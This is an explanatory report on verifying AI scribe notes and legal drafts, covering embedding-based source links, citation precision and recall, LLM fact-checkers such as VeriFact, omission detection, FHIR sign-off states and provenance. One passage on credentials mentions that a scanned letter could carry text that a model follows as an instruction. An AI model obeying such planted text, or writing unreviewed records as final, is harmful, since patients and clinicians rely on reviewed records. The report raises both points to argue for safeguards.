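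Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such neat labels, but they show the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether several embedding models placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to its negation. All-mpnet-base-v2, the model that Parambath and colleagues used, placed it closer to the paraphrase 71.45% of the time. On a harder test with three options, which combined negations with antonyms, it scored 31.32%, slightly worse than guessing. The best of the larger models reached 81.78% on that test, so a better embedding model would reduce the problem but not remove it.

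Numbers may be an even bigger problem than negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) measured how sensitive similarity scores were to changes in a sentence. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the sensitivity was 0.98 when an unrelated sentence replaced the original, 0.14 for a negation and only 0.01 for a changed number. Retraining the model on negated sentences raised its sensitivity to negation to 0.65 but its sensitivity to numbers only to 0.02. A summary that doubled a dose of amlodipine could therefore score almost as well as a correct one.

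The evidence from medical text is more limited but consistent with this. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model tested scored a small set of sentence pairs with opposite meanings higher, on average, than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. The set was too small for a significance test.

Cosine similarity can also be too low for a correct field. On the phone, the patient said that penicillin "did the same" as plasters. The field "Allergic to penicillin" is correct but shares only one important word with that statement, so it might score below 0.70 and count as unverified. Matching is probably harder for AI scribes than for chart summaries, because patients use different words from the ones doctors write.

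None of this makes the link itself useless. A doctor who clicks on "Not allergic to penicillin" and sees "Allergic to penicillin" highlighted will spot the error immediately. The word "verified" is the real problem, because it gives the doctor a reason not to click. A more honest label would be "closest passage found". (Software can instead have a second language model judge whether the passage supports the statement, but that check makes errors of its own.)

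### What the usability test measured

Parambath and colleagues tested the system in video sessions of about 30 minutes between November 2023 and January 2024 and published the paper in September 2026. The 46 participants were attending physicians, residents and medical students. They thought aloud while exploring AI summaries of two invented patient charts and checked whichever statements they chose.

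Participants rated the system highly, giving it an average of 86.25 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54) on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 participants gave a 9 or a 10 and six gave a 6 or below. Several explained that they normally have to scroll through a whole note to find where a statement came from.

The test did not measure how many errors participants caught, how long they took to check a statement or whether they judged the evidence correctly. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the study cannot show whether the links help clinicians find mistakes. The team had already refined the summaries using clinicians' feedback, so there may have been few mistakes to find. All three authors own shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the system.

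The score of 86.25 is good evidence that clinicians find one-click links pleasant to use. But a system that sometimes highlighted the wrong sentence might have scored just as well, since participants had no particular reason to notice.

### Counting good links

Three measures separate problems that a single accuracy figure would mix together:

- **Link precision** = links that support their statement / all links
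- **Link recall** = fully supported statements / all statements
- **Coverage** = source facts present in the draft / source facts that belong there

Researchers who study citations in AI search engines and chatbots use the first two, usually calling them citation precision and citation recall. A tool needs both. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) points out that an answer that cited every page on the internet after each statement would have high recall but low precision. The medical equivalent is a note in which every field links to the full recording, so the doctor still has to search the recording for the support.

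An invented appointment shows how the measures work. A man sees his doctor about gout, and the AI scribe drafts ten statements with 12 links:

| Statements in the draft | Links | Links that support | Statements fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five routine statements with one good link each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "Toe pain worse at night", which he said twice | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Allopurinol 100 mg once daily", with the drug and the dose in separate sentences | 2 | 2 | 1 |
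| "No fever", linked to the doctor's question and to his reply that he hadn't taken his temperature | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Took colchicine for seven days", linked to him saying that he stopped after three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Advised to drink less beer", which nobody said | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** | **7** |

Link precision is 9/12, or 75%, and link recall is 7/10, or 70%. The two allopurinol links count as supporting, although each proves only half of the statement, because together they prove all of it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* uses the same rule. The statement about beer has no link, so it lowers recall but does not affect precision.

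The conversation also contained 14 facts that belong in the note. The seven supported statements include 11 of them, since one statement can hold several facts, so coverage is 11/14, or 79%. The draft misstates two of the three missing facts, that the patient stopped the colchicine early and that he had not taken his temperature. It omits the third, that he once had a bleeding stomach ulcer while taking ibuprofen. Doctors often treat gout with drugs of that type.

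If the doctor deletes the three unsupported statements, precision and recall both rise to 100%. Coverage stays at 79%, and the note still doesn't mention the ulcer. A vendor could truthfully advertise perfect links for such a note, so buyers should ask for the coverage figure as well.

Anyone comparing tools by their link scores should ask who judged the links. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* used human judges, while *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) used another AI model to decide whether the cited passages supported each statement. Two tools with the same score may have met quite different standards.

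In ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition for research teams, one task was to link each sentence of a clinician's answer to the sentences in a hospital note that supported it. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five teams on the official leaderboard had precision of 82% to 88% and recall of 71% to 78%. Recall is the share of the experts' links that the software found, so even the best team on that measure missed more than a fifth of them.

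Finding more of the correct links usually means accepting more incorrect ones. Arvan and colleagues ran their model five times on each case and kept the links that appeared in at least three runs. In their development cases, requiring three runs instead of four raised the share of correct links found by 4.2 percentage points but lowered precision by 2.4 points.

Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, tried to recover missed links by adding pairs of sentences with a similarity score above 0.68, close to the threshold that Parambath and colleagues chose. On the 20 development cases, their best F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100) was 88.81 with the added links, compared with 83.39 for a version that relied on repeated runs alone. It fell to 80.41 on the 147 test cases, so a threshold that works well on a few development cases may do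 worse on other charts.

Clinicians had written the competition's answers, so nearly every sentence had support for the software to find. In that important respect, the competition was easier than real review. The results do not show how the software would handle an invented sentence. A matching program that always returns the closest passage would link that sentence to a passage too.

### Omissions and the reverse view

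The ulcer in the gout note and the penicillin allergy in the rash call have no fields, so there is no link to click for either. Improving precision or recall cannot fix this, because both are calculated from what the draft contains.

To expose an omission, the software has to start from the source rather than the draft. It lists the important facts in the conversation and looks for each one in the draft. It might then show the transcript with the facts already in the note greyed out, so the doctor only has to skim the rest. A six-minute call contains perhaps 900 words, many of them greetings and small talk.

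The woman with the rash mentioned plasters and penicillin in the same sentence. If the software works with whole sentences, the link to "Adhesive plasters" marks the whole sentence as used, and the software greys out the penicillin too. To find the missing fact, it has to split the sentence into two facts. An ordinary link could still help by accident, because a doctor who clicks on "Adhesive plasters" and reads to the end of the sentence will see the penicillin as well.

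Researchers have begun to build this reverse view. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for Thai clinical notes, instructs a model to list facts missing from the draft and give the numbers of the transcript passages that contain them, which in effect links each omission to its source. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) turns the gap into a question for the clinician. The model selects the one question that would do most to complete the note, or none if the draft already covers the conversation well enough.

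The difficulty, again, is deciding which facts belong in the note. If software reports every absence, a doctor could miss the warning about penicillin among warnings about omitted small talk. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a rule that flagged a note whenever any listed fact was absent also flagged 72.3% of the benchmark's clean notes, and a doctor would soon learn to ignore that many false warnings.

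### Links in clinical and legal products

AI scribes can link a note to both the transcript and the audio. Abridge calls its scribe's version Linked Evidence. When a clinician highlights any text in the note, the software highlights the corresponding passage in the transcript, and double-clicking that passage plays the original audio. The clinician can also search the full transcript by keyword, for example to find a mention of penicillin. This is a limited way to check from the transcript back to the note, because the clinician has to remember what to search for.

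Page and line references in deposition summaries need no special software, since the lawyer, the judge and the other side can all turn to the same page of the transcript. They also tend to last, because the numbers belong to the official document and not to a vendor's database. The main technical risk is that court reporters sometimes supply a rough transcript before the final one. If the page breaks move between the two, every reference in a summary of the rough version may be slightly off.

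Document-review tools often present answers in a table, with a row for each document and a column for each question. In the warehouse case, the worker's lawyer might load 340 maintenance documents and ask for each one's date, its author and whether it mentions the guard rail. Each cell can have its own link, so clicking a date opens the document at the line where that date appears. This works well because a cell usually contains a single fact.

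Cells that contain "No" are hard to check. If the tool reports that a document doesn't mention the guard rail, there is no passage to link to, and the lawyer can confirm the answer only by searching or reading the document himself. A link can also be too narrow. One cell may correctly show that a contract makes the landlord responsible for repairs, while an amendment in another row makes the tenant responsible.

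Clinical notes have a similar problem with negative statements. A draft might include "no known allergies" because the patient said she had none or because nobody asked. Only the first case has a passage to link to, so a negative statement without a link deserves more suspicion than a reader might give it.

### When the transcript is wrong or the audio is gone

Most links in a scribe's note lead first to the transcript, which speech-recognition software produces. If the software transcribed the conversation incorrectly, a reviewer who follows the link will find the same mistake in the transcript. In the orthodontic facemask example, a verbatim quotation of the wrong wearing time would pass an exact check against the transcript, and the reviewer could catch the error only by listening to the audio.

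A link that plays the recording is much more useful than one that only shows text, particularly for drug names, doses and the word "not". A deposition is different because its transcript is the official account of what was said, unlike an AI scribe's transcript of a clinical visit.

Links can play audio only while the recording exists, and Abridge's instructions for Linked Evidence do not give retention periods for recordings or transcripts. A clinic needs to get these periods from its contract, and it should ask about audio and transcripts separately. If the vendor deletes the audio first, the links will still open and look much the same, but the doctor can no longer check whether the software transcribed the conversation correctly. The links stop working once the vendor deletes the transcript too.

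Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings, which contain far more private information than the note, including things the patient mentioned in passing and would not want kept. The safest minimum is probably to keep the audio until the responsible clinician has signed off, since a link that expires earlier cannot support the review. But errors often surface later. The colleague who considers flucloxacillin a week after the rash call would benefit from hearing what the patient said about allergies, but can't if the clinic deleted the audio at sign-off.

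A compromise is to save the few words that support each field and delete the rest. The colleague could then see that the allergy entry was based on a remark about plasters and, if the software saved the whole sentence, penicillin. The saved words would still be the software's version of what she said, and they would include nothing from the parts of the call left out of the note.

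## Automated checks before the human reviewer

With a source link, the reviewer still has to open the passage and decide whether it supports the field. An automated checker tries to judge this first, using a language model to compare the draft with its source and flag anything that seems wrong for the reviewer. These checkers are now fairly good at detecting false statements but still poor at detecting omissions.

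### How a checker works

A typical checker works in four steps:

1. Software splits the draft into single statements. The examination field in the rash call becomes three: raised red patches on both forearms, no blistering, and no sign of infection.
2. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant passages from the source.
3. A language model reads the statement beside those passages and classes it as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
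4. The software flags the contradicted and unaddressed statements for the reviewer, ideally with the passages and a reason.

A flagged statement that the source contradicts usually needs correcting. One that the source doesn't address may be invented, but it may also be something true that the doctor knew from elsewhere and typed in. The strictness of the model's instructions also matters, as the census of three scribes showed.

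### VeriFact

Researchers at Stanford built VeriFact to check summaries of hospital stays against the patient's chart. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues described it in a January 2025 preprint, and the journal NEJM AI published the final version online that December. The charts in the study come from 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a research database of records from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

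Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a summary of each patient's stay. VeriFact split the summary into whole sentences or into single claims, such as "She was started on Aspirin", and split the patient's notes in the same way. It retrieved up to 50 facts from the notes for each statement, and the same Llama model classified the statement. VeriFact split one summary, about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, into 30 claims and classed 27 as supported. It flagged a claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, when the nursing notes showed they had done it for a procedure.

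Three clinicians labelled each statement. Their majority vote became the answer key, and other clinicians settled three-way splits. The labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one person would need over an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical AI summary. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, cites an AI judge that scored a summary in 22 seconds, compared with around ten minutes for a physician.

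In its best configuration, VeriFact matched the clinicians' judgments on 93.2% of statements from AI-written summaries (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 94.0%), according to Fox and colleagues, who cite the NEJM AI article. The final dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, August 2026), contains 13,070 statements and results from 54 configurations. The 93.2% figure is probably slightly too high because the best of the 54 was chosen on the same data.

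VeriFact's highest agreement with the clinicians' majority vote was 92.7%, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The preprint uses this to suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison favours VeriFact, because a typical clinician would agree more often with the majority vote than with a colleague. For example, if two clinicians call a statement supported and a third disagrees, two of the three match the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees.

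The clinicians agreed least about the statements a reviewer most needs to see. Among individual claims from AI summaries that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was only 34.0%. Selecting claims that someone objected to necessarily lowers this figure, but the clinicians' labels are still least certain where there may be an error.

VeriFact can go wrong at each step. When it split one summary into claims, it produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. Retrieval had the largest effect on the results. One configuration agreed with the clinicians 72.8% of the time with five retrieved facts per sentence, and 92.7% of the time with 50. The final judgement can also depend on the order of the facts. VeriFact rejected a claim that a patient was confused because he had taken Ambien, a sleeping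 pill, instead of methadone, but accepted it when the researchers listed the same facts by date instead of by relevance.

The software did worse on summaries that doctors had written, partly because the doctors knew things that were not in the notes. For single claims, agreement was 79.2% even when the two kinds of flag counted as one, compared with 88.8% for AI summaries. Chung and colleagues warn that the software may therefore do worse once a clinician has edited a draft. A clinic that runs the check only at signing may be running it on text that the software handles less well.

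The choice of source also determines which errors a checker can find. VeriFact assumes the chart is correct and complete, so for the woman with the rash, who has almost nothing on file, it would class nearly every statement as "not addressed". A scribe's checker needs the transcript instead, but only the records from her old practice would show that her amlodipine dose is out of date.

### How many flags are real

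Agreement of 93% sounds as though nearly every flag should be right. An invented note shows why it might not be. The note contains 40 statements, two of them false. The checker catches 90% of false statements and correctly clears 93% of true ones. On average, this gives:

| | False statements | True statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
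| **Total** | **2** | **38** | **40** |

The reviewer sees about 4.5 flags per note, and only 1.8 of them (40%) mark real errors. The checker wrongly flags only a small share of true statements, but false alarms still outnumber real errors among the flags because there are 19 times as many true statements as false ones.

This checker correctly judges an average of 37.1 of the 40 statements, or 93%, similar to VeriFact's headline figure. A program that passed every statement without reading it would be correct on 38, or 95%, but would catch none of the false ones. A buyer therefore needs separate figures for the share of false statements caught and the share of true statements cleared.

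As drafts improve, a smaller share of the checker's flags point to real errors. If the scribe improved to one false statement in every two notes, the same checker would raise 3.2 flags per note, of which 14% would be real. Clearing more true statements makes the flags more reliable by far more than catching a few extra false ones does. In the original note, a checker that cleared 99% of true statements would raise 2.2 flags, of which 83% would be real.

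A doctor who signs 25 notes a day would face about 110 flags, about 66 of them false. Reviewing all of them at half a minute each would take nearly an hour. The likely result is what hospitals call alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because most of the earlier ones were wrong. The doctor may then dismiss a real flag along with the false ones.

A doctor who reads only the flagged statements will sign notes containing false statements that the checker missed. In the example, about one in 180 unflagged statements is false, compared with one in 20 statements before the check, so it is reasonable to read the unflagged ones faster. But if the checker's misses are independent, roughly one note in five still contains a false statement with no flag.

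It is unclear how strong either effect is with these tools. Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact's labels with clinicians' labels but did not test whether seeing its flags made clinicians better or worse at reviewing drafts. The arithmetic gives the number of flags that would reach a doctor but does not predict how the doctor would respond to them.

The 40 statements do not include anything the draft left out. Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact does not address omissions, and source links do not address them either.

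### False statements and missing ones

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, released in August 2026 by the team behind the census of three scribes, tested the obvious check of giving a model the transcript and the whole note and asking whether anything is missing. The check barely works.

The researchers needed notes with known errors. They first considered using notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations, but their audit found material discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 notes. They instead had a model list the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then made one change at a time. This produced 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a flawed one. The flawed note was missing a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202.

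Removing a fact completely was hard because notes repeat information, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks. The researchers therefore also made pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

The study tested eight versions of a simple judge, all using the same model from the GPT family. The versions differed in whether the judge checked for accuracy alone or also for completeness, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. One measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the matching complete note, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing facts.

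In practice, a clinic has only one version of a note and no version known to be complete to compare it with. Among automated judges that wrongly flagged no more than 10% of complete notes, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human reviewers do not seem to be especially weak at catching omissions, though they miss many of them and many other errors too.

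The researchers tried five remedies:

| Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | Judges caught more omissions but also flagged more complete notes, up to 32% of them |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | Judges flagged fewer notes of both kinds |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | Slightly better at ranking pairs, but no usable detection on single notes |
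| Reword the prompt | An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes |
| Let software rewrite the prompt repeatedly | No gain on consultations the software had not seen |

The proposed explanation is that the judge model can compare the words of a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no words to compare. Most of the remedies only made the judge model more or less likely to raise a flag.

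A model from Google's Gemini family was a partial exception. With one of the same prompts, it caught about 20% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of complete ones. The GPT judges ran with their reasoning switched off, to match the cost limits of everyday use. With reasoning on, one of them improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on pairs with a missing fact, but it still did much better on false statements. A stronger model or a larger budget may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

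### Listing the facts first

Detection was better with the reverse check than with the open question. In the reverse check, the model lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each one in the note. For the rash call, one fact would be "The patient is allergic to penicillin", and the model would then only have to look for it in the note.

Most of the improvement came from judging each fact separately. On pairs with a missing fact, giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

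The software must also act on each of those verdicts separately. Notes with an omission contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, close to the 95.3% in complete notes, because one missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average. Flagging any note that lacked a fact graded as critical worked better.

The paper compares two ways of doing this. The first is a pipeline with separate steps for listing, grading and checking the facts. The second is a single prompt, produced by one of the automated rewriting attempts, that worked only once the model could reason at length.

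| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer sees | The missing fact and its severity | A score below ten |

The single prompt catches more problems, but a doctor who sees "9 out of 10" has to reread the note against the transcript to learn what is wrong. A pipeline flag such as "Penicillin allergy missing" takes seconds to check, so the pipeline's flags may be worth more to a busy clinic even though there are fewer of them. But the pipeline was much worse than the ordinary judges at detecting false statements, so it would need a checker like VeriFact beside it.

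Both methods nearly always failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. These failures can matter because in most of these pairs the fact was under a different heading. Both methods would probably pass a note about a rash that mentioned the penicillin allergy in the history but not in the allergy field. The paper suggests checking each section of a note separately, but nobody has yet tested this on the benchmark.

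The results also changed on real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from their census, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the notes with no verified error, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real errors, because the census had used a very strict standard for errors. With a new threshold chosen on these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions and flagged 5.2% of the notes with no verified error. A clinic would have to set its own threshold on its own notes and should not expect the vendor's published rates to hold.

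The result calls for some caution because the winning method resembles the way the researchers built the test. Both begin by listing facts from the transcript. The researchers respond that a cruder fact-listing method with its own prompts also ranked the pairs well. A physician who did not know which judge had produced which verdict also sided with the pipeline in all ten disagreements he reviewed. However, he co-wrote the paper, and no outside clinician has checked the omission labels. Composo, the team's company, also has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. Its own production judge was among those tested and scored 0.52 on missing facts, barely better than chance.

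### Checking legal citations

Legal citations are easier to check automatically than statements in a clinic note because they specify where a case is published. *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954), begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports. Software can recognise this citation format in a brief, look up the reference in a case database, and compare the name, court and year. If a draft gave the same reference for *Smith v. Jones*, the software would find *Brown* and flag the mismatch.

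Checking whether a cited case exists is nearly mechanical because the software can look it up in a database without interpreting anything, although a real case can look invented if it is missing from the database. Checking a quotation is similar, since the software only has to search the opinion for the quoted words.

It is much harder to check whether the case supports the point. Suppose an AI draft for the injured warehouse worker states that an employer who knows about a loose guard rail is liable for any fall, and cites a real decision. A search of the opinion finds almost the same sentence. That sentence might be the court's ruling, or its summary of an argument that it rejects two pages later. It might come from a dissent, which is an outvoted judge's opinion and is not binding. Or the court might have decided only that a jury should hear the claim, without deciding whether the employer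 was liable.

A language model can try to check a lawyer's statement about a court opinion the way a clinical checker does, by retrieving passages from the opinion and classifying the statement as supported or unsupported. The model needs enough of the opinion to identify who is speaking and what the court finally decided. The check also requires information the opinion can't contain, which is whether a later court overruled the decision. Legal research services sell tools called citators that track how later courts have treated a case, but a case that is still good law may be irrelevant to the lawyer's point.

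There may be no agreed answer to whether a case supports an argument. Lawyers on opposite sides routinely disagree about how far a ruling extends, and sometimes only the judge's decision settles it. Software that puts the same green tick beside "this case exists" and "this case supports you" would hide the fact that the second claim is open to dispute, and a lawyer in a hurry might take confirmation that a case exists as confirmation that it supports their argument.

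Omissions are harder to detect in law too. Software could list the admissions in the 212-page deposition and check the summary for each one, which might recover the supervisor's concession on page 143. But the evidence for that method comes from medical consultations, which are far shorter than a deposition. A brief may also leave out a decision that goes against the client. To catch that, software would have to search every relevant decision that could bind the court, find the adverse ones, and then check whether the brief mentions them.

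## How software holds a draft back until someone confirms it

Source links and automated flags can prevent a bad entry only if someone acts on them before the record changes, so the gate holds the draft back until someone confirms it. Besides providing an "Approve" button, the software has to establish who pressed it, which version they were looking at, and whether anything has changed since.

### Five states and who may change them

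A gate is easiest to understand as a set of states, with a rule for each move between them. The last column gives the nearest status in FHIR, a standard that record systems use to exchange health data.

| State | What has happened | Who or what may cause it | FHIR status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The AI has written or revised the text | The AI's account | Partial |
| Under review | A named clinician has opened the draft | That clinician | Partial |
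| Confirmed | The clinician has signed one particular version | Only the responsible clinician | Partial |
| Written | The signed version is in the record | The record system, after checking the sign-off | Final |
| Amended | A newer signed version has replaced it | An authorised clinician, with a fresh sign-off | Amended |

A draft can also return to an earlier state. It goes back to "drafted" if the doctor asks the AI for a rewrite, and to "under review" if the text changes between sign-off and the write to the record. A deadline may trigger a reminder or delete an old draft, but it should never confirm one, because notes could then be signed off without the doctor reviewing them.

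FHIR, a standard published by HL7, divides a record into units called resources, such as one allergy, one prescription or one document. Each document has a status code. HL7's *Composition Status*, part of release 5 of the standard, defines "final" as complete and "verified by an appropriate person". It doesn't have separate codes for a draft that nobody has opened and one that a doctor is halfway through reviewing, so the AI scribe or the record system has to track the difference.

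HL7 changed the meaning of the code "preliminary" between releases 4 and 5. In release 4, it describes a document that may be incomplete or unverified. In release 5, it means that verified early results are available, and an unverified draft is "partial". A program that moves data from release 4 to release 5 without changing the code would mark an unread AI draft as partly verified.

Hospitals held notes back long before AI scribes existed. A list of note statuses from the Veterans Health Administration (2026) includes "uncosigned", the usual term for a note that still needs a supervisor's signature, and maps it to "preliminary" in FHIR. Software can hold an AI draft in much the same way as a trainee's note. But a "final" status doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the note, because any program with permission to write final documents can mark unread text "final".

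### What the AI's account may do

Every program that connects to a record system signs in with its own credentials, which the system uses to restrict what the program can do. The scribe's credentials should allow it only to create and revise drafts. If it tries to save a document as "final", the server should reject the request.

Draft-only credentials are safer than giving the scribe full write access and instructing the model to wait for approval. The instruction might work nearly every time, but the model could take "yes, that's fine", said to the patient, as approval of the note. A programming error could also send the wrong command, or a scanned letter in the chart could contain text that the model follows as an instruction. With draft-only credentials, each of these failures leaves an unwanted draft for somebody to delete instead of changing the record.

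The case for limited credentials is stronger for AI agents, programs in which a model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through other software. An agent might read a blood result, add a diagnosis to the problem list, draft a letter and prepare a repeat prescription. The doctor has no single document to sign at the end, so the software needs to hold each change until a doctor confirms it. A doctor could approve several changes together, provided the screen shows every one and not just the agent's summary.

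The agent also needs its own identity. If it works through the doctor's login, the server cannot distinguish its requests from the doctor's, and the log will list the doctor as the author of everything the agent writes.

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide, still in development, to marking health data that AI has produced or changed. A July 2026 build suggests recording human verifiers, automated checks and other AI agents as participants in producing an entry. HL7 acknowledges in the build that workflows with several agents are complex to capture. Such a log helps an investigator afterwards, but only permissions can block a change to the record.

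### Signing the version on the screen

Suppose the doctor in the rash call opens the draft at 10:05. While he reads, a nurse adds latex to the patient's allergy list. At 10:06 he signs, and the software replaces the list with the one in his draft, which contains only "Adhesive plasters". The latex entry disappears, although neither of them made a mistake.

FHIR has a standard defence against this. HL7 gives every resource a version ID, which the server sends in a header called an ETag. A program updating the resource includes the version it started from. On Spine, the NHS's national system, the server returns a conflict error if that version is out of date and rejects any update that doesn't include one, according to the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* describes a similar check. In the example,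 the server would reject the doctor's update, and he would see the latex allergy before trying again.

This protects the record from an outdated write, but it does not prove which text the doctor read. The scribe might have regenerated the note while the old text was still on the doctor's screen. The sign-off should therefore include a fingerprint of the text on that screen, a short code calculated from every character. Before the write, the software calculates the code again from the current draft. If the two codes differ, the sign-off no longer counts and the draft goes back for review. Showing the doctor only what changed, such as "5 mg" becoming "10 mg", would save him from rereading the whole note.

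Changes to the source are harder to handle because the draft may stay the same. If the patient's old prescription history, with the 10 mg dose of amlodipine, arrives at 10:05, the software should reopen the medicines field and leave the other five alone.

The software can sensibly reopen a signed-off field when its linked source changes, or when the chart's allergy or medication list does. Cancelling the sign-off after every change to the chart would be unworkable in a hospital, where new measurements arrive all day. If the history arrives after the draft has been saved to the chart, the original sign-off stands as a record of what the doctor confirmed, and the software can propose an amendment.

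### One field's entry in the log

FHIR keeps this history in a resource called Provenance. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines it as a record of the entities and processes involved in producing or influencing a resource. *Provenance*, a page from the software vendor ModMed, says the activities covered include one that "signed a version of a resource". Software that holds a draft until sign-off needs this link between the signature and the version. Provenance can also point to one element inside a resource, so it can document a single field.

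Here is an invented entry for the medicines field, after the doctor has seen the prescription history:

| Item | Entry | Where FHIR can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the draft | Amlodipine 5 mg once daily (draft version 3) | Earlier version of the resource |
| Source link | Call audio, 3:41 to 3:48 | Provenance: entity |
| Model version | Scribe model 4.2 | Provenance: agent (author) |
| Reviewer | Dr Pell, signed in with her own account | Provenance: agent (verifier) |
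| Time | Opened 10:05:40, confirmed 10:06:12 | Provenance: occurred |
| Action | Changed to 10 mg, then confirmed | Provenance: activity |
| Source for the change | Prescription history from previous practice | Provenance: entity |
| Value written | Amlodipine 10 mg once daily | Current version of the resource |

The entry keeps both the AI's value and the doctor's, because without the AI's value nobody could later work out how often reviewers correct the scribe. Linking to the exact seconds of audio would probably require an addition to the standard format, because HL7's guide describes links to whole input documents.

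In the November 2026 build of its guide, HL7 requires a label on every resource that AI has influenced but leaves Provenance optional. The label does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output, so a system can follow the guide and still leave the next doctor unable to tell a checked entry from an unchecked one. A clinic that wants the reviewer's name and the time of review recorded needs to ask for Provenance in its contract.

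Even a complete log entry looks the same whether the reviewer compared the field with its source or only glanced at it and clicked, except perhaps for the time she took. The July build suggests that readers may be able to rely on AI results "with less scrutiny" if a human has verified them, which is reasonable if the reviewer made that comparison.

### How much confirmation fits into a visit

Confirming a draft takes time, and AI scribes save less time than their reputation suggests. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not. They worked at five American academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. Access was associated with 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system per eight hours of scheduled patient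 time (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7).

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in those eight hours. The 13 minutes saved is then 39 seconds per visit. That figure already accounts for whatever reviewing the clinicians in the study normally did, so any new checking would reduce it. If the note has 30 fields and each takes five seconds to confirm, confirmation takes 150 seconds. The doctor would then lose 111 seconds per visit, or 37 minutes over the day, compared with having no scribe.

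| Method | Added time per visit | Left from 39 seconds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign-off for the whole document | 5 seconds | 34 seconds | One click can cover a note that nobody read |
| Confirmation of all 30 fields | 150 seconds | None (111 seconds over) | Clicking may become automatic |
| Confirmation of five high-risk fields | 25 seconds | 14 seconds | Errors in other fields get no extra attention |

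The 39 seconds is only a rough guide. It assumes 20 visits a day, which is much busier than the study, where clinicians averaged between 20 and 30 visits a week. With ten visits in eight hours, the same saving comes to 78 seconds each. The average also includes many clinicians who had a scribe but seldom used it. The 32% of adopters who used it for at least half their visits saved 21.3 minutes, or 64 seconds per visit at 20 visits. The study was not a randomised trial, and at four of the five sites clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain some of the saving.

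Other studies measured the time per appointment directly. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* reports a saving of 2.4 minutes (144 seconds) in the record system from July to September 2024, enough time for almost 30 confirmations. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, cites a much smaller saving. In a study of 3,442 physicians, time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. Scribe users therefore saved about 12 seconds more than non-users, enough to confirm two fields.

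Five seconds is also a low estimate. In that time the doctor can read "Amlodipine 5 mg once daily" and click, but can't open the link and listen. If listening takes 15 seconds, checking two fields would take most of the 39 seconds, and checking all 30 fields would take seven and a half minutes.

Confirming only allergies, doses and orders therefore looks like the best compromise, as long as the reviewer also reads the note. Allergies and medication lists formed the largest cluster of errors in Fox and colleagues' census of three scribes, but 82% of the findings fell outside that cluster. In the rash call, the rule would not prompt the reviewer to check the invented examination.

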